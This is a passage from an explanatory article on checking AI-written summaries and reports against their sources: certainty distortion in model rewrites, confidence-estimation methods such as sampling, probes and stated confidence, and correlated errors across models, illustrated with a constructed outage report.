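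Checkers with similar overall scores can make different errors. GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. One of its decision models, working alone, accepted 89.1% but caught only 66.6%. At these rates, in a text with 90 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones, GauntletScore would catch about eight of the unsupported claims and wrongly flag about 16 supported ones. The single model would catch about seven and wrongly flag about ten. With either checker, someone has to review the flagged claims, and two or three unsupported claims would be missed.

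Long summaries of long sources are especially hard to check. On one set of full-length news articles, the single decision model detected only 21 of 57 unsupported claims, while GauntletScore detected 33. GauntletScore was right on 15 claims that the single model got wrong. For eight of those, the difference came from checking the summary one sentence at a time, which is a good reason to split a text before checking it.

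LLM judges can also give different verdicts when a check is repeated. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 split answers into claims and GPT-5.4 checked each one against the cited passages. Repeating the procedure changed 10–14% of the verdicts, although overall rates moved by no more than four points. A single run may be enough to compare two systems, but it is not enough to determine whether a report has accused someone fairly.

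If no source is available, a program can search for evidence online, but the results are much worse. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes a study in which models rated claims on a finer scale than true or false. Using only their built-in knowledge, they scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on macro-F1, where 1 is perfect. They still did poorly with web search, and curated evidence helped more. A web search is also unlikely to find the logs for an outage inside a company.

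### Why a dropped "may" gets through

Most support checkers give a yes-or-no answer about content, so they can accept "The rash is a reaction to the new soap" when the doctor said only that it may be. Some instructions make this more likely. In one fact-checking prompt, *RankJudge* (2026) instructs the judge to ignore hedges and conversational filler, and to accept reasonable inferences as grounded. These instructions may suit a test of whether an assistant invents facts, but such a test can't show whether the assistant exaggerates them.

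Bai and colleagues included this error in their tests as "Modify Predictions". It turns a speculation into a fact, for example by changing "The company forecast growth" to "The company grew". GPT-4.1 correctly labelled 85.9% of the errors in the category that includes it, and GPT-5 correctly labelled 63.5%. The category also includes swapped relations between people or things, so neither figure measures how often a model detects a lost hedge.

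The models did far worse when an error reversed the direction of a link between two events, such as by swapping cause and effect. GPT-5 labelled 16.7% of these errors correctly, and GPT-4.1 and o3 labelled none correctly. The models may have detected the errors but chosen the wrong label. Still, a report that swaps cause and effect can blame the wrong party, so a checker should verify the direction of each causal link separately.

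A better instruction is to check that the text matches its source in both content and strength. Under the rubric in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a summary is faithful only if it keeps the claim's original meaning and "epistemic strength", and there is a separate label for added hedging. If a source reports that a study confirmed something, a summary that says only that it "may" be true also changes the claim.

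To find out whether a rewrite has made a text more certain, the checker has to compare each claim with its original. A drop in the number of hedges doesn't show this, because words expressing certainty may have dropped too. Wake and colleagues found both drops when they compared summaries of medical videos with the transcripts.

### Measuring certainty distortion

The most thorough study of this problem is by Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. For a source text and a model's rewrite of it, they define the change in expressed certainty as:

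δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

Here c is how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1. The rewrite sounds more certain than the source if δ is positive and less certain if δ is negative. Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites in which δ isn't zero, however large or small the change.

Scoring the two texts separately and subtracting one score from the other worked badly. Older classifiers could detect many decreases in certainty but hardly any increases, because they already gave ordinary scientific statements nearly the highest score. When "suggested" became "strongly support" in one sentence, a classifier's score rose only from 0.997 to 0.999.

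Belem and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 mini compare the texts directly. They labelled the texts "Text A" and "Text B", without indicating which was the original, and asked which stated its main finding more confidently. The model chose from five options, ranging from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B", then judged the same pair in the opposite order. If the two answers agreed on the direction but not the size of the difference, the researchers used the milder one. If the answers pointed in opposite directions, they counted the pair as a tie. The two orders gave conflicting answers for 7–18% of the science pairs across the models examined, so judging each pair only once would have produced many arbitrary choices.

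An early version of the judge detected 99 of 100 deliberate decreases in certainty and 91 of 100 deliberate increases. On 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, it reported nine increases and four decreases. Some of the distortions reported below may therefore be false alarms, and more of these may be increases than decreases. But models had written these "equal" versions too, and may have made some of them more certain by accident.

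The researchers compared the judge with people by collecting ratings of 240 pairs from 129 annotators. The annotators agreed with each other only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's correlation with the group's average view was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for the typical annotator. So the judge predicts how a group of readers would see a pair better than one reader does, though it will still often be wrong about a single pair. All these pairs came from the science tasks, so the medical results below lack this human check.

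### How often rewriting changes certainty

The study used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they sounded uncertain. Models had to paraphrase a scientific finding, rewrite it for *The New York Times*, paraphrase an X-ray sentence, or simplify one for a patient. The table gives the percentage of rewrites whose certainty changed.

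| Model | Science paraphrase | News rewrite | X-ray paraphrase | X-ray simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

These figures include slight changes. If we count only pairs in which one text was "clearly" more confident, the distortion rate in the news task drops to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Most of the changes are therefore slight, and whether they matter depends on how the text is used. In a medical or legal document, even a slight change could affect a decision.

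Three of the five models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them, in both science and medicine. The other two, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B, strengthened and weakened claims about equally often in the science tasks. On X-ray reports, GPT-5.4 nano strengthened claims three times as often as it weakened them, while Llama weakened claims more often than it strengthened them.

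The changes are easy to overlook because the rest of the sentence stays accurate. For example, one scientific finding was that happiness at having a child "may be strongest" the first time, and Gemini changed this to "is strongest". In the news task, Claude and Gemini often used openings such as "Researchers have" and stronger verbs such as "discovered".

Dropping a hedge also shortens a sentence, so part of the increase in certainty could come from models shortening the text. Belem and colleagues tested this by looking only at rewrites within one word of the source's length. In the news task, about 45–55% of these rewrites still sounded more certain than the source for several models.

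The judge also found changes in certainty in the human-written news versions, but in only 23.9% of them. This isn't a fair comparison between people and models, because the journalists had their own editorial aims and possibly more information, and nobody had asked them to rewrite a single sentence. The researchers had also kept only findings whose news versions closely matched them in content, which may have excluded some of the more distorted ones. Still, the comparison suggests that models aren't just reproducing the average distortion in science news.

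Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased X-ray sentences, 20% sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five, with the model paraphrasing its own previous output each time. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". Each step looks minor, so the final version needs comparing with the original, not just the previous version. In the science tasks, by contrast, most of the change happened in the first round.

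### Larger models and longer texts

Larger models did not consistently distort less. In the news task, distortion fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 66.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and 55.7% for Opus 4.7. It also fell from 75.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 69.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Within the GPT-5.4 family, it was 44.3% for nano, 39.5% for mini and 46.1% for the full model. The Claude and Gemini models differ in version as well as size, so their improvement might come from either.

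In the news task, 15.1% of the full GPT-5.4 model's rewrites sounded more certain than the source and 31.0% sounded less certain. The tendency to exaggerate is common but not universal, so a checker should look for changes in both directions.

The tests ran from March to May 2026 and didn't include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Results for larger models were mixed, so it isn't safe to assume that these newer ones preserve a source's level of certainty. The same pairwise test would show whether they do.

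Belem and colleagues also tested whole documents. When models paraphrased or summarised 500 academic abstracts, 15.0–24.8% of the matched claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3.1 to 11.3 times as frequent as decreases. For full X-ray findings, only 2.0–5.0% of the matched sentences changed in certainty. These figures are less reliable than those for single sentences because the judge also had to match the claims, and the researchers haven't compared its results with human judgements.

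### What an instruction to preserve certainty achieved

A user might first tell the model not to change how certain the text is. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the science prompts, one after another. The first two were to preserve the meaning and not to hallucinate, and the third was "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text."

Together, the three instructions cut average distortion from 64.3% to 41.9% in the news task and from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrasing. The first two reduced the errors but left increases more common than decreases. Adding the third made increases and decreases about equally common.

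This balance can be misleading. If a model strengthens 20 claims in a hundred and weakens another 20, its average certainty may not change, even though it has misrepresented 40 claims. The instruction is worth including because it takes almost no effort, but each claim still needs to be checked. Belem and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, having a second program compare each rewrite with its source and reject those that change the certainty.

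### Questions for checking a summary

A list of specific questions makes it harder to overlook a change in certainty. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 questions for checking summaries, many of them about certainty, attribution and causes. Several repeat each other, and a "yes" is a fault on some and the right answer on others. In the list below, every "yes" is a possible fault. The list condenses the 30 questions, adds one about weakened claims, and takes the one about suggestions from a checklist in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026). The examples are invented.

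| Question | Source | Summary with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Has a hedge disappeared? | The valve may be worn. | The valve is worn. |
| Is the wording stronger? | The test suggests a leak. | The test proves there is a leak. |
| Has a plan or forecast become an event? | The firm plans to replace the pump. | The firm replaced the pump. |
| Has a suggestion become a decision? | Ana suggested closing the site. | The team agreed to close the site. |
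| Has a condition or exception disappeared? | The pump overheats if the filter is blocked. | The pump overheats. |
| Has a claim become weaker? | The valve was open. | The valve may have been open. |
| Has a statement or action moved to someone else? | Ana said that Ben left early. | Ben said that Ana left early. |
| Has one person's view become a fact? | Ben thinks the seal failed. | The seal failed. |
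| Has a causal link appeared? | The alarm rang after Ben left. | The alarm rang because Ben left. |
| Have cause and effect changed places? | The leak caused the power cut. | The power cut caused the leak. |

For each "yes", the checker should quote the relevant words from both the source and the summary. If an LLM judge can't produce both quotations, a person should check that claim. The exception is an added causal link, because the source may contain nothing to quote.

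Sheth and colleagues' results suggest that such questions help modestly. They tested the model Qwen3-235B on news summaries in eight languages other than English. Its balanced accuracy was 70.1% when it judged each summary directly and 74.3% when it answered the 30 questions first. Passing the answers to a small program trained on English examples raised this to 74.9%. The 30 questions also cover plain factual errors, so these figures don't show how much the certainty questions contributed.

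Longer or stricter checklists can reject good summaries. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, one round of changes to a checklist cut the pass rate for consistent summaries from 78.4% to 54.9%. Anyone adopting a list like the one above should first try it on summaries that careful readers have approved. If many of them fail, the questions or the judge's instructions need changing.

### The outage report and its record

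The constructed outage report states all eight of its claims flatly (grade 3). The table below gives a verdict on each claim, based on comparing it with the logs, the graph and the chat message. The last column shows the highest grade the record justifies.

| | Claim | What the record contains | Verdict | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An engineer deployed a change at 14:02. | The deployment log | Supported as stated | 3 |
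| 2 | Errors rose from 0.2% to 11% at 14:09. | The error graph | Supported as stated | 3 |
| 3 | The change caused the outage. | The order of events, and "maybe the deploy?" | Possible but stated as fact | 1 |
| 4 | A test was required. | Nothing | Without support | – |
| 5 | The engineer skipped the test. | Nothing | Without support | – |
| 6 | The engineer was careless in skipping it. | Nothing | Without support | – |
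| 7 | Someone rolled the change back at 14:31. | The rollback log | Supported as stated | 3 |
| 8 | The rollback fixed the problem. | Recovery by 14:40, but also a database failover that finished at 14:36 | Possible but stated as fact | 1 |

The third question matters most for claims 3 and 8. A checker that accepts reasonable inferences could approve both, because the change came before the errors and the rollback came before the recovery. But the failover is another possible explanation, and the chat contains only a "maybe", so the record supports nothing stronger than "may have".

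Claims 4 to 6 have no source passage to compare them with. Adding "may" wouldn't fix them, because the record gives no reason to suspect that the engineer skipped anything.

Someone might object that the record contains no test result, and that this in itself suggests that nobody ran a test. Whether it does depends on how likely the result would be to appear in the record:

strength of the evidence = P(no entry | test skipped) / P(no entry | test run)

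Suppose the company stores test results in a separate system. The deployment log would then have no entry whether or not the engineer ran the test, so both probabilities and their ratio are 1, and the missing entry is not evidence either way. Now suppose that 98% of completed tests leave an entry in this log. A missing entry would then be 50 times as likely if the engineer had skipped the test as if they had run it (1 divided by 0.02), and it would be strong evidence for claim 5. The constructed record doesn't show which situation applies.

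Even strong evidence that nobody ran a test would not settle claims 4 and 6. The company may not have required a test for this kind of change, or the engineer may have had permission to skip it. An investigator would need the deployment rules, the test system's logs and the engineer's account to settle these points.

Automatic checkers can miss this accusation. The prompt in *RankJudge* tells the judge not to extract claims that something is absent, unless the source directly contradicts them, because "absence is not verifiable at claim granularity". "The engineer skipped the test" is in effect a claim that a test didn't happen. A judge following this rule could leave it off the list of claims, and the most damaging sentence in the report would go unchecked.

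## Checking a text when there is no source

When a chatbot answers a question from what it learned in training, there is no document to check the answer against. A checker can still find out whether the answer sounds surer than the model was. This means estimating the model's intrinsic confidence in each claim and subtracting it from the claim's expressed certainty:

gap = expressed certainty − intrinsic confidence

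Both quantities run from 0 to 1. A positive gap means the wording overstates the model's confidence, and a gap near zero means the claim is faithfully calibrated. A small gap doesn't show the claim is true, because a model can have high confidence in a false claim.

| Method | Access it needs | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probability of each word the model wrote | Almost nothing | They reflect the choice of wording as well as doubt about facts |
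| Repeated sampling, including semantic entropy | Text only | Often ten or more extra answers, plus comparing them | A model can repeat the same error |
| Probes | The model's internal states and labelled examples | Training, then almost nothing | They can pick up on the type of question instead of the model's confidence |
| Asking for a number | Text only | One short question | The number depends on how one asks |
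| Comparing different models | Text from several models | A few answers from each | Models share errors |

### Repeated sampling

Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question several times in fresh conversations and comparing the answers. Suppose a model has written about a town library, and a checker asks it ten times when the library opened. Five answers give 1931, three give 1934 and two give 1928. The checker groups answers by meaning, so "It opened in 1931" and "The opening was in 1931" count as the same answer.

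Semantic entropy turns the groups into one number:

SE = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. For groups of 5, 3 and 2 answers, the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The entropy is 0 if all ten answers are identical and 2.30 if all ten are different.

Figures from different studies may not be comparable. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes each group's probability from the model instead of counting answers, and gives every group equal weight in the average. With the shares above, its formula gives about 1.17.

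Semantic entropy describes the spread of answers to a question, so it would be 1.03 whether the text said 1931 or 1928. To check a particular sentence, it is better to count how many new answers contradict it:

conf(s) = 1 − (answers that contradict s) / (all new answers)

Liu and Cohan's *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* uses this measure, with an LLM judge to spot the contradictions. Suppose the text also states that "The architect came from Leeds," and four of ten new answers name another city. The model's confidence is then 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The sentence has no hedge, and people rated the flat statement in an earlier example between 70 and 85 out of 100. By that standard, the wording overstates the model's confidence by 0.10 to 0.25, or by 0.4 if we count a flat statement as fully certain, so "probably came from Leeds" would be closer.

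Ten answers give only a rough estimate of the agreement rate. If six of ten agree, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.31 to 0.83, and if thirty of fifty agree, it is about 0.46 to 0.72. Stopping as soon as the answers settle can reduce the number of samples needed. In a simulation in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), this took 20 samples on average instead of 50, with the same error rate.

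The formula can overstate confidence in long texts. An answer that doesn't mention the architect's origins can't contradict the sentence, so it raises the confidence just as an answer that agrees does. An invented detail that appears in only one text could therefore get a confidence of 1. A checker can avoid this by asking about the detail directly ("Where did the architect come from?") or by counting agreement, contradiction and silence separately.

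The answers must also be free to vary. A setting called temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At zero, the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so a checker can learn nothing from their agreement. Ding's study used a temperature of 1.0.

Semantic entropy works better on some kinds of questions than on others. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026), it detected errors at close to chance level on two sets of four-option questions.

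### Token probabilities and internal states

A model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing one. The average probability of the chosen tokens is a measure of confidence that takes little extra computation, because the model has already calculated those probabilities. However, the same fact can be put in many ways, so any one wording may have a low probability even when the model's confidence in the fact is high. Many commercial systems also don't reveal these probabilities.

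In a related method, P(True), the checker shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability the model assigns to the word "true". This avoids the problem of wording but needs the same access.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal states, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. Researchers train the probe on examples with known labels, such as right and wrong answers. Once trained, it takes almost no computation to run. It needs access to the model's internals, so in practice the model must be open-weight or its developer must cooperate.

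Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, compared these methods on three open models and three sets of questions. They used AUROC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen right answer a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | TriviaQA | Mathematics |
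|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.55–0.60 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.64–0.76 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.60 | 0.63–0.74 | 0.64–0.78 |
| Probe on several averaged states | 0.73–0.76 | 0.77–0.82 | 0.70–0.83 |

The probe had a clear advantage on common misconceptions but hardly any on trivia, where token probabilities did about as well. The best states to read usually came from the middle of the network, but the researchers had no principled way to choose them in advance.

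A probe's success may also come from features of the question. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained probes to predict from the prompt alone whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, and compared them with a simple classifier based only on which words the question contained. On factual questions, the classifier did at least as well in 9 of 11 tests against a probe at the earliest layer where probes became useful. Some topics are harder than others, and a question's words reveal its topic. Probes at later layers did beat the classifier, but picking the best of 21 layers after seeing the results inflates their scores. Anyone who buys or builds a probe should ask for this comparison.

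### Asking the model for a number

The easiest method is to ask the model how sure it is, preferably in a new conversation, because models rate answers more highly when the answers are presented as their own. Two studies from the second half of 2026 examined the numerical confidence ratings that models give.

Zhang and colleagues asked 30 open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the probabilities the models gave to their chosen answers. Across eight sets of questions with fixed options, the average correlation was only 0.135. It was 0.48 when both measures were first averaged for each combination of task, model and prompt. A model's ratings can therefore look sensible on average but be little help in judging an individual answer.

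The ratings bunched near the top of the scale, which caused much of the problem. If nearly every answer gets a 9, the rating can't separate good answers from bad ones. Instruction-tuned models had a calibration error of 0.29, compared with 0.19 for base models. Adding criticism, approval or even irrelevant text to the prompt raised the ratings but weakened their link to the model's probabilities. Telling the model to make its ratings reflect its internal probabilities didn't significantly help.

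Ghosh and colleagues tested whether different ways of asking a model for its confidence measure the same thing. They set their hypotheses and success thresholds in advance, then gave five Qwen2.5 models factual and mathematical questions. The models expressed their confidence as a percentage, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and by choosing whether to answer or pass when a wrong answer lost two points and a right answer earned one.

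If all three formats measured the same underlying confidence, they should rank the answers in a similar order. The researchers required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 but found only 0.13 between percentages and labels, 0.25 between labels and passing, and −0.07 between percentages and passing. The stated percentage was 90 or higher in 87% of cases, yet the models passed on more than a quarter of those same questions. A percentage from a single prompt may therefore reflect the prompt more than the model's confidence.

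The study also compared stated confidence with probes and with agreement among ten sampled answers. Calibration error alone is a poor basis for this comparison, since well-calibrated figures may still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), takes both properties into account:

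Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers, so it is the same for every method on the same questions. These are the results for the 842 questions that had all three signals:

| Signal | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score (lower is better) |
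|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the best calibration and the worst resolution. Agreement had twice its resolution, at about ten times the cost.

Zhang and colleagues found large errors in stated confidence, while Ghosh and colleagues found small ones, probably because Ghosh and colleagues used questions with known answers to recalibrate their scores before comparing them. Someone who asks a chatbot for a percentage gets an uncorrected score.

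Their recommendations also differ, but they are compatible. Zhang and colleagues allow stated confidence a limited role in ranking answers, if someone has first tested it on similar questions. In a small trial, GPT-4.1 nano answered each question 16 times. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting each vote by its stated confidence raised this to 78.3%. Ghosh and colleagues advise against relying on stated confidence alone, but the weighted vote also relied on sampling.

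Ding's smaller comparison used 50 hard science questions, too few to separate the three methods. The correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement among samples, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). So the advantage of sampling is likely but not certain, and its size probably depends on the model. Ghosh and colleagues used models with at most 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

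Stated confidence also has limits when a model investigates something over many steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the run, when an agent would write its report.

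### What a model's hedges reveal

Most texts contain hedges instead of numbers. A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still use it consistently, in which case a checker could learn what it means for that model. Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They define a hedge's marker internal confidence (MIC) as the model's average confidence in the sentences that contain it:

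MIC(E) = (1/S) × Σ conf(s)

Here E is the hedge, S is the number of sentences that contain it, and the sum runs over those sentences. The confidence of each sentence, conf(s), comes from repeated sampling as above. If a model writes "I think" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the MIC of "I think" is 0.7. The study required at least ten uses of a marker, and it also treated the absence of a hedge as a marker.

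A hedge's MIC predicted the model's confidence fairly well on new questions from the same set, with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 depending on the model. On a different set of questions, the error was larger for every model, ranging from 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A table of what "perhaps" means for a model, built from trivia questions, would therefore be unreliable for medical questions.

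Different hedges also had similar MICs. Within a set of questions, the standard deviation of the MICs was only 8% to 29% of their average. For example, if a model's hedges had an average MIC of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 20% of that, most of the MICs would lie within about 0.14 of the average. The confidence of individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1, so uniform confidence doesn't explain the similarity.

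The order of the markers at first seemed stable. For most models, the rank correlation between different sets of questions was at least 0.68. But much of this came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. The published excerpt of results without the unhedged ones shows large drops for four of five models:

| Model | Rank correlation, all markers | Without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|
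| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Whether a model hedges usually carries some information about its confidence, but its choice between "perhaps" and "probably" carries much less. Larger models were more consistent from task to task but didn't separate their hedges any better. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error across tasks, but its MICs were among the most tightly bunched. Telling models they were good at sensing their own uncertainty bunched the MICs even more in all four models tested, although earlier work had found that this prompt helped match human readings of hedges.

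Liu and Cohan found that models roughly preserve the order of their markers, while Ghosh and colleagues found near-zero correlations between formats. These findings are compatible because a MIC is an average over many sentences, whereas Ghosh and colleagues compared answers one by one. Zhang and colleagues' results show how much averaging can improve a correlation. Checking a report means judging single sentences, so the weaker correlations are the relevant ones.

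### When a model is consistently wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Ding's study measured how often this happens. In a graduate course, 53 participants drew 265,000 samples from three GPT-4.1 models, usually comparing 50 answers to the same question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and from a mathematics competition.

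GPT-4.1, the largest of the three, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the science entries. Of those consistent answers, 48% were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried it, even though they all wrote their own prompts.

These models date from April 2025 and mostly answered without reasoning first, so the 48% shouldn't be applied to current models. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, 28% of its highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with 39% without reasoning. The questions were also very hard, and a few may have had wrong answer keys. With current models too, agreement has to be tested against known answers before anyone can treat it as a probability of being right.

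Some of the agreement came from the order of the options rather than the subject. When Ding shuffled the four options, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer on only 35% of questions and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both avoided option D whatever it contained. A checker who uses multiple-choice questions should therefore shuffle the options between samples.

Context can also make a model consistently wrong. Zhou, Medina and Chawla had a model rewrite the supporting passages for a set of questions to include plausible errors. Three models then answered each question 15 times. With the false passages, they answered many questions wrong nearly every time, including questions they had mostly got right without them. Their uncertainty stayed low, and in some cases fell, when it should have risen because the passages conflicted with what they had learned.

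In one example, Qwen2.5 7B was told that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 US election. When asked who the president was, it gave "Oliver" a higher internal score than it had given "Joe" without any context. An accusation in a chat log could similarly raise the score a model gives that accusation when it writes a report, and generating the report again from the same log would only repeat the accusation.

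### Comparing different models

One way to catch consistent errors is to put the question to other models. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, developed such a method at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It works in three steps:

1. Measure how much the model's own answers differ from each other in meaning. This is its self-disagreement (AU).
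2. Measure how much its answers differ from those of a group of models. This is the total uncertainty (TU).
3. Subtract the first from the second. The remainder (EU) is the disagreement that the model's own variation doesn't explain.

AU = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

TU = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the group's

EU = TU − AU

Suppose a model names the same wrong architect ten times. Its aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is 0, so sampling that model alone would detect no uncertainty. If the average similarity between its answers and the group's is 0.3, then epistemic uncertainty (EU) and total uncertainty (TU) are both 0.7.

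The main experiments used five models of similar size from different companies on ten tasks. Two answers from each model took no more sampling than ten from one. Averaged over the five models, total uncertainty was better than self-disagreement at telling right answers from wrong ones on every task. The AUROC rose by 0.15 on questions that require combining several facts and by 0.13 on translation from German. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

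The method works best when a question has one right answer. Good summaries of the same article can differ a lot, so disagreement between models on a summary is not a sign of error. Gains were also small on school mathematics and on questions about scientific papers. An incident report has many acceptable wordings, so it would be better to compare models on one specific question at a time.

In MIT's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says the easiest way to get a suitable group of models is to take them from different companies. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times out of 14 (71%), compared with an expected rate of 38%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so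 6 times out of 12, which could be chance.

Other studies have found the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agree more on their errors if they come from the same company, and if they are more accurate. The second finding suggests that better models alone won't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

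Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, and their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims pass both. With a correlation of 0.3, about 2.5% pass both, five times as many. The maximum is 5%, when the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts.

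Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models, drawn from 15 open models, judge true and false claims. In the worst case they report, 37% of the claims both models accepted were false. Reading the models' internal states with probes made both models more accurate, but their errors remained just as correlated. Pairing models from different families cut the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

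This result doesn't necessarily count against the MIT method, because the two studies used different tasks. A true-or-false judgement has only one wrong verdict, so two models that are both wrong must agree. A question such as "Who designed the library?" has many wrong answers, so models that don't know the right one are more likely to give different answers. Open questions are therefore better for exposing errors. With either kind of question, disagreement between models is a good reason to doubt a claim, but agreement is a much weaker reason to trust it.

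Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave each model a claim and its opposite separately, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if both models do this, they share an error. The check misses cases where a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are then consistent.

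For the outage report, a suitable pair is "The engineer ran a test before deploying the change" and "The engineer did not run a test before deploying the change". "Ran the required test" and "skipped the required test" would be a bad pair, since both are false if the company didn't require a test.

### Blame claims about private events

Suppose someone gives a model the record of the constructed outage ten times, and all ten reports state that the engineer skipped a test. By the sampling formula, the model's confidence in the claim is 1. But this agreement is not evidence that the engineer skipped anything:

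strength of the evidence = P(reports agree | test skipped) / P(reports agree | test run) = 1

The record contains nothing about tests, so the model would have received the same input if the engineer had run one. The event happened inside one company, so the model can't have learned about it in training. It would therefore have produced the same ten reports whether or not the engineer ran a test. For public facts, models' agreement does depend on the truth, because they learned that Paris is the capital of France, for example, from texts that say so because it is true.

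The ten reports may agree because skipped tests are common in outage stories, or because the user asked which safeguard had failed. Other models were trained on similar stories and would get the same prompt, so including them in the comparison doesn't help. Asking the model for a percentage doesn't help either, because it has nothing to base one on.

Disagreement between reports can still show that a claim needs a hedge. If six reports attribute the outage to the configuration change and four to the database failover, the sentence "The change caused the outage" has a confidence of 0.6 and should be hedged. It should be hedged even if all ten reports attribute the outage to the change, because the logs and the graph are consistent with both explanations.

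Answers that don't mention a claim are an especially serious problem when the claim is an accusation. If one report accuses the engineer of skipping a test and the other nine don't mention tests, none of them contradicts the accusation, so the formula again gives a confidence of 1. A checker should count those nine as failing to support the accusation, and then look for a record of the test.

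## Writing the requirement

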